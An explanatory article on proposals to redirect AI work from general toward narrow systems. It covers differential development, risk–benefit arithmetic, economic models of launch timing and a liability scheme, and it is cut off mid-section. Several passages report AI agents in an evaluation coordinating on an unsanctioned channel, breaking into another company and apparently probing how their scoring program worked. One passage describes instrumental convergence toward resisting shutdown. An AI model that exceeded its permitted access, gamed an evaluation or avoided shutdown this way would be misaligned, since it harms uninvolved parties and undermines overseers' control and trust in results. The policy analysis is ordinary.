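# Redirecting AI development toward narrower, safer uses

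## What redirecting AI means and why it is being proposed

Redirecting artificial intelligence (AI) means moving people, money or computing power from building ever more general AI systems to other work, usually building systems with one bounded job, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Some supporters fear that general systems will become dangerous before anyone can control them reliably. Others do not share that fear but think the field has picked a poor goal or that science is losing researchers to chatbots. Critics reply that redirection would delay benefits that only general systems can bring, and that rivals would keep building such systems anyway. The idea predates the current AI boom. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that societies may be unable to stop a lucrative technology but can affect how fast it develops, and perhaps which technologies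 arrive before it.

### Narrow and general systems, tools and agents

Narrow AI is built for one bounded domain. An email spam filter, for example, only sorts messages. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is general AI. It can draft a letter to a landlord and find the error in a spreadsheet, though nobody built it specifically for either task. Many researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the most general kind of system, roughly one that matches people across most intellectual work, but they disagree about the exact definition.

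Tool AI informs or assists a person who stays in control, as when a navigation app proposes a route and the driver decides whether to take it. An AI agent takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. For example, an agent asked to book a weekend trip within a budget compares flights, picks a hotel and pays.

An AI system's range of tasks is separate from how much it acts on its own. A share-trading program is narrow but trades all day by itself, while a general chatbot can explain a blood test and leave the decision to the patient. Proposals for "narrow tools" therefore combine two requirements, a limited range of tasks and limited independence.

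### Four policies with similar names

A company might have a hundred researchers, eighty working on a general model and twenty on software for drug discovery. Slowing all AI development, for instance with a heavy tax on computing power, would hold back both groups. A pause on only the most capable general models would stop the eighty from training a stronger one without affecting the twenty. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a March 2023 open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. But a pause doesn't move the eighty to other work, so they could spend it preparing the next model.

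Redirection without a limit draws researchers to narrower work without restricting anyone. A foundation might, for example, pay for thirty new posts in drug discovery. The effect on the general model depends on where those thirty researchers come from. If they leave the group of eighty, that group loses more than a third of its staff. If they come from universities, there is more drug discovery, but the general model is finished just as soon. Redirection with a limit funds the new posts and also caps the general model, so the researchers displaced by the cap have somewhere to go. This requires the most from governments, since somebody has to define and enforce the cap.

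Public arguments often blur these differences. *We Should Slow Down*, an August 2026 blog post, calls on government to slow the pace so that fragile social institutions can adapt, but it doesn't suggest what researchers should do instead. By contrast, the blogger Dubach, in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, wants talent and institutional attention to return to scientific AI, but he doesn't propose a cap on chatbots. He argues that scientific AI was short of people, not money, because the chatbot business had drawn them away.

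### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom came to the idea through pessimism about bans. If a feasible technology has large commercial potential, he thought, it is probably impossible to prevent, at least where it needs no rare materials or large plants and many independent powers could develop it. Imperfect regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals. It is not enough for a self-replicating machine, where a single breach could be fatal to everyone. (The most capable AI models do need large plants, in the form of data centres, so his pessimism applies to them with less force than to software that runs on a laptop.)

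That left the rate of development, and possibly the order. He called the resulting policy differential technological development. It would hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this would mean putting vaccines, sensors and diagnostics ahead of new biological weapons.

Anders Sandberg gives the example of quantum computers and encryption in *Differential Technology Development*. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use. Quantum-safe encryption would withstand it, and several organisations, including Google and the US National Security Agency, are working to deploy it first. Secrets would be exposed only if the computer arrived before the new encryption, and only for the years between the two.

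As a hypothetical example, if the computer arrives in 2035 and the encryption that protects against it in 2040, the world is exposed for five years. If the encryption arrives three years earlier and the computer two years later, the gap closes, although the world still ends up with both. Delaying both by ten years leaves the gap at five years. Slowing everything equally doesn't reduce this kind of risk unless people use the extra time to work on the protection.

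The order in which technologies arrive matters most when the damage is permanent. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long ocean voyages. He argues that if vaccines had come first, the New World could have escaped its massive pandemics, and that inventing them later could not help the people who had already died.

Some protective technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons began to do in the 1960s. Others, like the new encryption, reduce the harm without changing the technology. Still others are substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less danger, as solar power can when it replaces coal. Narrow AI is proposed mainly as a substitute, so much of the argument depends on whether it can replace general AI. A protein predictor can do so for someone who wants protein structures, but not for someone who wants an assistant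 for any office task, because that benefit comes from generality.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned Bostrom's idea into advice for research funders, regulators and companies. Their model case is low-emission energy, which governments advanced to reduce the harm from another technology. They recommend looking for such interactions across a whole portfolio of technologies instead of judging each invention alone. They present the approach as one lens among several and don't claim that it replaces broader governance. It works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change its timing, and they judge that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, Sandbrink (2024), *Risk-sensitive innovation*, keeps the argument under a new name.

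Foresight about technology has a mixed record. Sandberg recalls the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors let him publish the work because they thought it was worthless, and American engineers used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg expects redirection to work worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict, and in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. AI comes close to both descriptions, partly because researchers and chips working on a general model are unavailable for anything else. In favor of redirection, he points out that a protective project needs only one willing funder, whereas a ban fails if one developer defects.

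Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a defensive variant in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). His approach, which he calls "d/acc", is to speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers, and to prefer those that do not concentrate power.

Someone can fully accept differential development and still oppose moving effort out of general AI, because the principle does not settle whether general AI is one of the technologies to delay. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human, among the technologies worth having early. He wrote that it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between nanotechnological weapons and the defences against them, and that people would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. Sandberg reports that this argument is still in dispute. For AI itself, he thinks the most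 plausible protection is research on alignment, the work of giving a system goals that are safe for people. He doubts that restricting what systems do will be enough, because restrictions rule out many of the most valuable uses.

### The path Demis Hassabis would have preferred

Demis Hassabis runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. In 2026, in *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, Cleo Abram reminded him he had once said he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer, and asked what the field had gained and lost by moving faster.

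Hassabis answered that in his ideal world, the best scientists would have worked towards AGI together, in an effort like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and made sure they understood each step. That might have taken a decade longer, or even two. In the meantime, they would have built many specialised systems like AlphaFold, and the public would have benefited from the results, perhaps cures for cancer, new materials or new sources of energy. Such systems could use the general algorithms being developed for AGI without being general themselves.

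AGI is still the goal in this account. Hassabis would have reached it later and more carefully, with narrow tools making the wait worthwhile. He describes a delay that would have come from scientists agreeing to work together, not from a legal limit.

He attributes the outcome to several developments rather than a single decision. Language turned out to be easier for machines than even optimists had expected, huge numbers of people started using ChatGPT, and commercial competition, along with rivalry between the United States and China, began to drive development. He also sees benefits in the faster route. Progress has been quicker, and because people can try systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, society adapts in steps instead of meeting AGI all at once. Millions of users also find faults that in-house tests would miss. His preferred path would lose this benefit,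 because a system kept in the laboratory for twenty years would go without public testing for that time.

AlphaFold is the best evidence of how much narrow tools would have delivered during the wait, and it has already brought large gains for research. By Hassabis's figures, it has predicted structures for around 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, and over 3 million scientists use it. The gain for patients is still a forecast. Abram had trouble finding a drug that a patient could now take because of AlphaFold, and Hassabis told her that most of the work was still in basic biology, with some drugs in clinical trials.

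Hassabis also has a stake in this account, because his own company competes in the race he is looking back on. He still criticises that race. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June that he worries about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wants regulation quick enough to keep up. *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, The Wire's review of Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, lists the CERN-like body among the failed experiments in governing AI that Mallaby documents.

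### The case against AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a goal, however fast or slowly it is pursued. Their position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describes six "traps" that keep a field from choosing good goals and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

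One trap the paper describes is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the term "AGI" assume that they share an aim. Vague aims also make bad science worse, because nobody can refute a claim about something undefined. Researchers presume value-neutrality when they present the political and ethical choices in definitions of intelligence as technical. In the "goal lottery," people adopt goals because of luck or incentives instead of merit. The paper's example is OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which makes economic value stand in for every scientific and social consideration. "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. The last trap, "normalized exclusion," occurs when disciplines and communities have no part in setting the goals.

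As a remedy, they propose multiple specific goals, chosen with wider participation. If the field needs a common aim at all, they suggest supporting and benefiting people.

This amounts to redirection without a limit, and someone who thought AGI perfectly safe could accept every step. Its weakness is practical. If incentives determine the goals, as the goal lottery implies, then a good argument addressed to researchers will not change what the companies that pay them do. Those companies have also kept building systems that do more kinds of work each year, even though the final aim is vague.

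The proposed uses for AI vary with the motive for redirecting it. Besides cures, energy and materials, Hassabis told Abram that he would like governments to apply AI to public health, education and electricity grids. Dubach names protein folding, materials, fusion and genomics. The economist Daron Acemoglu favours domain-specific systems for economic reasons. Hassabis describes games as a proving ground for AI, and says DeepMind's victory at Go in 2016 convinced him that its methods were ready for science. He adds that general models such as Google's Gemini now need those same methods, so work on games has not stayed separate from general AI. In one of Sandberg's thought experiments, humanity develops rockets before nuclear weapons, and settlements in space make extinction by nuclear war less likely.

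### Why the question became urgent in 2026

By 2026 general AI systems were improving quickly enough to make a decade of careful work seem long. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* at 16 hours or more. METR considers its tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours.

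Newer results show the same trend. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve completely, in March 2026, the best model scored about half a percent. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model had scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard test set-up. A single benchmark can exaggerate progress. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found in a September data insight that the leading score had risen at a fast but steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

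AI also does a growing share of AI research, which raises the prospect of recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. Anthropic said in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a less favorable result from an outside test. Agents given the questions behind two unpublished papers did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

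Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI agents being tested in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the field. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR published a brief independent investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI later halted part of its training for two weeks, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

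OpenAI had given these agents a bounded job, but that did not make them narrow systems. They could still communicate, coordinate and attack a company that had no part in the test. The same agents would keep those abilities if they were assigned to medicine or energy, so redirecting AI to reduce this kind of risk has to change which systems people build as well as how they use them.

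## Deciding whether the risk avoided is worth the benefits delayed

Delaying general AI also delays whatever good it would do. People who favour a delay expect it to lower the chance of disaster, and many hope that narrow AI will provide much of the benefit in the meantime. Simple arithmetic shows how far the risk has to fall for a delay to be worthwhile.

### A break-even calculation

Purely as an illustration, suppose a general AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, and a policy delays it by five years. The delay would then allow 30 million preventable deaths a year, or 150 million in total. That is about 1.8% of the 8.2 billion people now alive, so the delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it allows if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 1.8 percentage points, for example from 10% to 8.2%.

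Now suppose narrow AI could provide 60% of the same benefit during those five years. The delay would then mean losing only the remaining 40%, or 60 million lives, and the break-even point would fall to about 0.7 points.

The delay breaks even if it cuts extinction risk by b, where b = (1 − k) × s × D × T ÷ N. Here k is the share of the benefit that narrow AI supplies anyway, s is the share of deaths that general AI would prevent, D is the number of deaths per year, T is the delay in years, and N is the number of people whose lives count.

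| Assumptions | Lives the delay costs | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 150 million | 1.8 points |
| Narrow AI supplies 60% of the benefit | 60 million | 0.7 points |
| General AI prevents one death in 20 | 15 million | 0.2 points |
| 82 billion future people also count | 150 million | 0.17 points |
| The delay removes no risk | 150 million | none: the delay is a pure loss |

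Counting future generations lowers the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay, because extinction would also prevent their lives. But general AI might protect them from other causes of extinction. If it would remove 0.1 percentage points of such risk each year, a five-year delay would add half a percentage point. The delay would have to reduce extinction risk from AI by more than that to lower the total risk, however many future people we count.

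The example also counts every death equally. If the people general AI saved lived ten more years on average, while the victims of extinction lost forty, the break-even figure would fall from 1.8 points to about 0.5.

Whether 1.8 points is a lot depends on the starting risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, cite a survey of AI experts whose median estimate of existential risk was about 10%. From that starting point, a 1.8-point reduction would require safety research to cut the risk by about 4% of its current level each year for five years. If the starting risk were 1%, no delay could break even in the original example, because even removing all the risk would not make up for the delayed benefits.

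### How much risk a delay could remove

The gravest fear is that people will lose control of a system more capable than they are. A system pursuing almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, since both help it reach the goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replies in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI behaviour is hard to predict from first principles and that neat theories about it often turn out wrong. The mathematician Olle Häggström answers in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei should then explain what he has seen in the laboratory that contradicts instrumental convergence.

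The July attack on Hugging Face showed that current agents can do serious things their developers never intended. It is much weaker evidence about extinction risk, and it doesn't provide a probability to use in the calculation.

An essay in the magazine Persuasion rejects the fear almost entirely. Its author argues that intelligence is a subjective label for many different abilities, so it makes little sense to ask when machines will pass the human level. The author sees AI that writes software as only the latest in a long line of programming languages, each closer to ordinary speech than the last, and expects self-improvement to level off, as nearly all real processes do.

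However, self-improvement could level off only after producing a system that people cannot control, and the argument does not establish when it would level off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need runaway self-improvement or a single measurable "intelligence". The essay is more convincing against the claim that disaster must follow soon after AI begins to do AI research.

Doubt that AI will become powerful also weakens the case for hurrying, because a system too limited to escape human control is probably too limited to halve the world's death rate. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2023) similarly argues that AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the same future in which it raises living standards most. A sceptic who lowers the estimate of danger therefore has to lower the estimate of benefit too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

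Misuse is a separate risk. The Persuasion author accepts that someone could use AI to design a contagious and deadly virus, but replies that the same systems could design vaccines, perhaps even one that works against every such virus. However, a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture before it protects anyone. Redirection might not help much either. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that specialised AI systems could spread the ability to make bioweapons, so a shift towards biology could increase this risk.

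Institutions adapt slowly, which is another reason for delay. Earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to widespread use. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI, points out that AI advances in months. Governments may write bad rules if they act early, or lose the chance to act if they wait. Some changes are also hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

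Hassabis's point about adapting in steps applies here too, since a society that waited might have no more experience when it met a more capable system. *Radical Optionality* recommends building governments' capacity now, which they can do however fast AI develops. The break-even calculation counts only deaths, so anyone who expects severe social disruption short of extinction has a reason for delay that it leaves out.

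### What a delay could cost

Bostrom thinks AI development is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, to which critics often compare it. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will certainly die without treatment. Likewise, he writes, a world without superintelligence is not safe, because 170,000 people already die every day.

The comparison leaves out consent. A heart patient who chooses an operation risks their own life, whereas a developer who launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Häggström says that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that requiring the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population is reasonable. He finds nothing about consent in Bostrom's paper.

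Poor people might have the most to gain from speed. In Jones's analysis, a poor person benefits more from each extra dollar and so has reason to accept a larger gamble for a much higher standard of living. Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. If a government gives their interests extra weight, the best launch date is earlier. This assumes that the gains reach them, but general AI could greatly raise the world's average income without doing much for the poorest.

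General AI might also protect people from other catastrophes. The Persuasion author suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the usual warnings and asking which sounds more plausible. The essay lists threats that AI could help with, such as pandemics, asteroids, runaway climate change and the collapse of supply chains or power grids.

Sounding plausible is poor evidence that a claim is true. Several items on the list, such as designing vaccines and tracking asteroids, also call for specialised tools, which can be narrow. The argument therefore counts more against a ban on all advanced AI than against redirection. The case for general AI is stronger for problems that no specialised tool covers. For instance, Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could advise on world-scale decisions and help countries coordinate to avoid war.

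The case for redirection therefore depends heavily on how much narrow AI can supply, which is k in the formula. Supporters say that most technology has always been specialised, and that people do well with separate cars and aircraft, for example. Critics reply that somebody still has to choose the problems, build a tool for each and combine the results, and that general AI might do all of this at once. AlphaFold partly supports both sides, because it has greatly helped research but its benefits for patients are still only forecast. There is no good estimate of k, and the 60% in the example is an assumption.

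### The danger of lasting stagnation

A delay may not end on schedule. Bostrom worries that a short pause could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who means to go in but balks at the cold water, because people may postpone the launch again each time the date arrives. This could happen even if nobody is inconsistent. Decision-makers who are neither very old nor very ill may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then their successors may have their own reasons for delay.

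Even a small chance of a much longer delay matters. In the example, suppose there is a 2% chance that the five-year delay lasts a hundred years. If deaths stay at 60 million a year, the extra 95 years would lead to 2.85 billion preventable deaths. Two percent of that is 57 million, which raises the break-even point from 1.8 percentage points to 2.5.

An expiry date would make drift less likely, but the date might arrive before anyone had made the system safe. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and he worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. The risk of stagnation is therefore mainly an objection to strong, well-enforced limits. Funding more work on narrow AI without capping general AI could hardly produce a permanent ban, but it would also remove less risk, because general AI might arrive just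 as soon.

### Trading growth against extinction

Three formal models replace parts of this rough arithmetic with explicit assumptions. They use some of the same letters for different quantities, so each symbol below applies only to the model being discussed.

Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. In his first model, the only choice is T, the number of years to run an advanced AI. Each year the AI runs, consumption per person, c, grows at a rate g of 10%, and there is a 1% chance, δ, that everyone dies. The value of a year of life to the person living it, v(c), is measured in years of consumption. In the United States, v is about 6, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000 a year.

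Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is less than g. It is therefore best to stop when v(c) = g/δ, which here equals 10. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and an extra dollar adds less to their lives.

How fast v rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and v rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption grows 55-fold and the total chance of extinction reaches one in three. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling however much consumption grows, and society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

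The result is just as sensitive to δ. At 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of life, so society should never start under either value of γ. Jones says he made up the two risk figures for illustration.

In his second model, AI poses a single, immediate risk instead of an annual one. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If AI raises growth to 10%, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% when γ is 2, and 1.9% when γ is 3. Even infinite consumption raises these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%.

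Longer lives make far more difference than extra consumption. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limits rise to 29% and 26.5% with growth at 10%. This is because extra consumption soon stops adding much, while years of life gained are directly comparable to the years of life risked.

Jones compares AI with no AI and doesn't consider narrow systems, but his formula can show how they would change the acceptable risk. If narrow AI halved the death rate by itself, general AI would add only faster growth, and with γ at 2 the acceptable risk would fall from 29% to about 4.3%. If narrow AI achieved 60% of that reduction in deaths, the acceptable risk would be about 16%. In this model, it is much better to redirect effort to medicine than to work that mainly raises consumption, because longer lives are what justify taking large risks.

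Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only raises consumption, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner discounts the future less, because a long future is at stake. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because every later generation gains too. Jones gives a simpler example in which the number of births is fixed. Doubling the lifespan then doubles the population at any one time, so someone who wants to maximise total well-being would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt that total well-being is the right thing to maximise. His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse.

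The model leaves out safety research, so waiting cannot make the AI safer in the model. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing. In the corrected version, some pause is best for certain parameter values.

### Learning before adopting

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a risky new technology across its sectors. The old technology's quality, Q_O, grows at rate g_O, while the new technology's quality, Q_N, grows at a faster rate, g_N. In each sector the new technology produces α × Q_N, where α measures how well it suits the work.

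The new technology may or may not turn out to be disastrous. Society's current estimate of the probability that it will is μ, and if there is a disaster, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. It then does damage of δ_i × Q_N a year in each sector i that uses the technology. With probability η, a sector that has adopted it cannot go back. People discount the future at rate ρ. Sector i should adopt when:

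αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ_i − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the chance that a disaster happens now and traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

Waiting helps because each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming, μ, starts at 20%, and a disaster that does come takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that adopt the new technology cannot switch back. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, it should take almost 60.

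Damage grows with capability, so a faster-growing technology does more harm when it goes wrong and should spread more slowly. The delay is mostly in the dangerous sectors. By the adoption rule above, the safest sectors would begin adoption after about 9 years with the faster-growing technology and about 18 with the slower one. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

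In this model, companies adopt the technology too early because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, using it in dangerous sectors before safer ones. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that companies ignore, would correct both problems. Since governments may not know enough to set such taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman also consider barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe, while allowing it in the others.

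This supports starting with bounded uses, but the limit applies to where people use a technology, not to how general it is. It would not stop a developer from building a more capable model, and a model can cause harm before any sector adopts it, as OpenAI's agents did during a test. The long delays also depend on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly through use, they learn less by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman note that trying the technology in a few sectors might then make sense.

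Some economists prefer to address harm after it occurs. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing lines of research and finds that legal liability often works better than restrictions set in advance. Liability can work for a faulty medical tool, because the people harmed can sue and the company can pay damages. It offers much less protection against a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible, and none against extinction.

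### Choosing when to launch

Bostrom measures the tradeoff by the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching now beats never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is this high because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

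The choice is rarely between now and never, so his next model asks how long to wait. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today, and let g be the fraction of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year. The matching continuous rate is r = −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm. The annual death rate is m₀ before launch, set at 1/40, and m₁ after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400. The best waiting time, t*, is:

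t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression inside the square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. If it removes only 1% a year, the model's best choice is to launch immediately even at 50%, because people would die during the wait while the risk fell only slightly. That last result is fragile, since the best wait in the same case becomes 29 years when Bostrom discounts future years of life at 3%.

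The answer also depends heavily on the death rate before launch. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 2.5% of people, or about 205 million, die every year. By Bostrom's count of 170,000 deaths a day, the true number is about 62 million, or 0.76% of the population. Most people die old, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model assumes. Putting 0.76% into the formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about eleven years. The true wait is probably somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

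Bostrom then separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the real system to study. In one scenario, AGI is available immediately and the starting risk is 20%. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three to four months, 25% a year for the following year and 5% a year for the next five years. The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years. His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before deploying it.

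This approach is nearly the opposite of redirecting effort away from general AI now. It depends on the finished system being safe enough to study. If the system could escape or do serious damage during testing, the period that Bostrom values most would also be among the most dangerous.

One of his variations is more favourable to redirection. If medicine could sharply reduce deaths without AGI, waiting longer for a safer launch would do less harm. If people became confident of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years, he suggests, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, since most people alive today could still expect to see it. The advance could come from narrow AI or from medical research that uses no AI at all. He thinks such an advance is more plausible if AGI is still decades away, and he expects clinical trials to slow any early gains.

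All these results leave out people who are not yet born. According to a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom had planned to analyse their interests too but set the subject aside for reasons of length. Häggström objects that the subject is too important to postpone, especially for a philosopher known for arguing that future generations count. He also doubts that the model reflects what living people want, since few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for a thousand-year life.

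An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), does take humanity's long-term survival as the goal. In its model, waiting makes AI safer but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, so the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would remove no more risk than a year of waiting adds. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should, so a developer acting in its own interest could launch too early even if it fully understood the danger.

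## Drawing the line between narrow and general systems

A government that wants to cap general AI and leave narrow AI alone has to define which systems count as general. Developers need to know before they start an expensive project, and inspectors need a test that different people would apply in the same way. The everyday meanings of "narrow" and "general" are too loose for this. For example, a chemistry model might work in only one field but still read research papers, plan experiments and write its own software, which is much of what a general assistant does.

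A rule could distinguish narrow from general systems by their properties, the computing power used to train them, the field where people use them, or whether they pursue goals. Each criterion allows different systems and would give developers different ways to get around the rule.

### Autonomy, generality and capability together

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes the heaviest legal responsibility for systems with all three properties and lighter rules for systems that lack at least one. He himself classifies the driverless car as narrow and autonomous. The other rows below apply his definitions.

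| System | Acts on its own? | Does many kinds of work? | Highly capable? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes, at predicting proteins | Ordinary liability |
| Driverless car | Yes | No | Yes, at driving | Existing vehicle rules |
| Chatbot that only answers | No | Yes | Yes, in many subjects | Ordinary liability |
| Research agent | Yes | Yes | In some tasks so far | Strict liability once capable enough |

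Under strict liability, the company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution, so a victim doesn't have to show that it was careless, as they would under ordinary liability. Aguirre also wants liability to be "joint and several", meaning a victim can claim the full amount from any company responsible. In some cases executives would face criminal charges. A developer could avoid all this by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or by guaranteeing that people can control it.

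In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre asks that such a guarantee include a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. One way to provide this is to prove mathematically that a program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can do this now for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes that AI will help extend the method to much larger programs.

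The scheme would cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were general, worked without close supervision and were good at breaking into computers. It would not cover AlphaFold. Research agents are harder to classify. An engineer might consider the agents in the test by Kirgis and colleagues experts while a scientist might not, and the developer's legal position would depend on who was right.

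Autonomy is the easiest property to disguise. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that only answers questions. A customer writes a short program that asks the chatbot for the next step in a task, carries it out, reports what happened and asks again. The model hasn't changed, but the customer now has an agent. If the agent caused harm, joint liability would let the victim sue the chatbot's developer as well as the customer, but the developer would reply that it had sold a passive system. A law would have to specify whether courts should judge passivity by the model or by the finished product.

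A developer could also disguise generality by building fifty narrow systems and a program that sends each request to the right one. Aguirre would allow such combinations, even very capable ones, if people can monitor how the parts work together and no single part comes close to AGI. His scheme relies more on human control than on narrowness for these systems.

He thinks systems with only one or two of the properties can still be dangerous. A passive model could help someone make a chemical weapon, and an advertising system could learn to hold one particular person's attention. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrolled AGI to a pet tiger. Because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, he also wants strong restrictions on which models companies may release publicly.

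### Counting the operations used in training

A developer can estimate how much arithmetic a model's training will take before the model exists, but nobody can reliably test the model's capabilities that early. A limit on training compute can therefore apply before anyone has built a dangerous system. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

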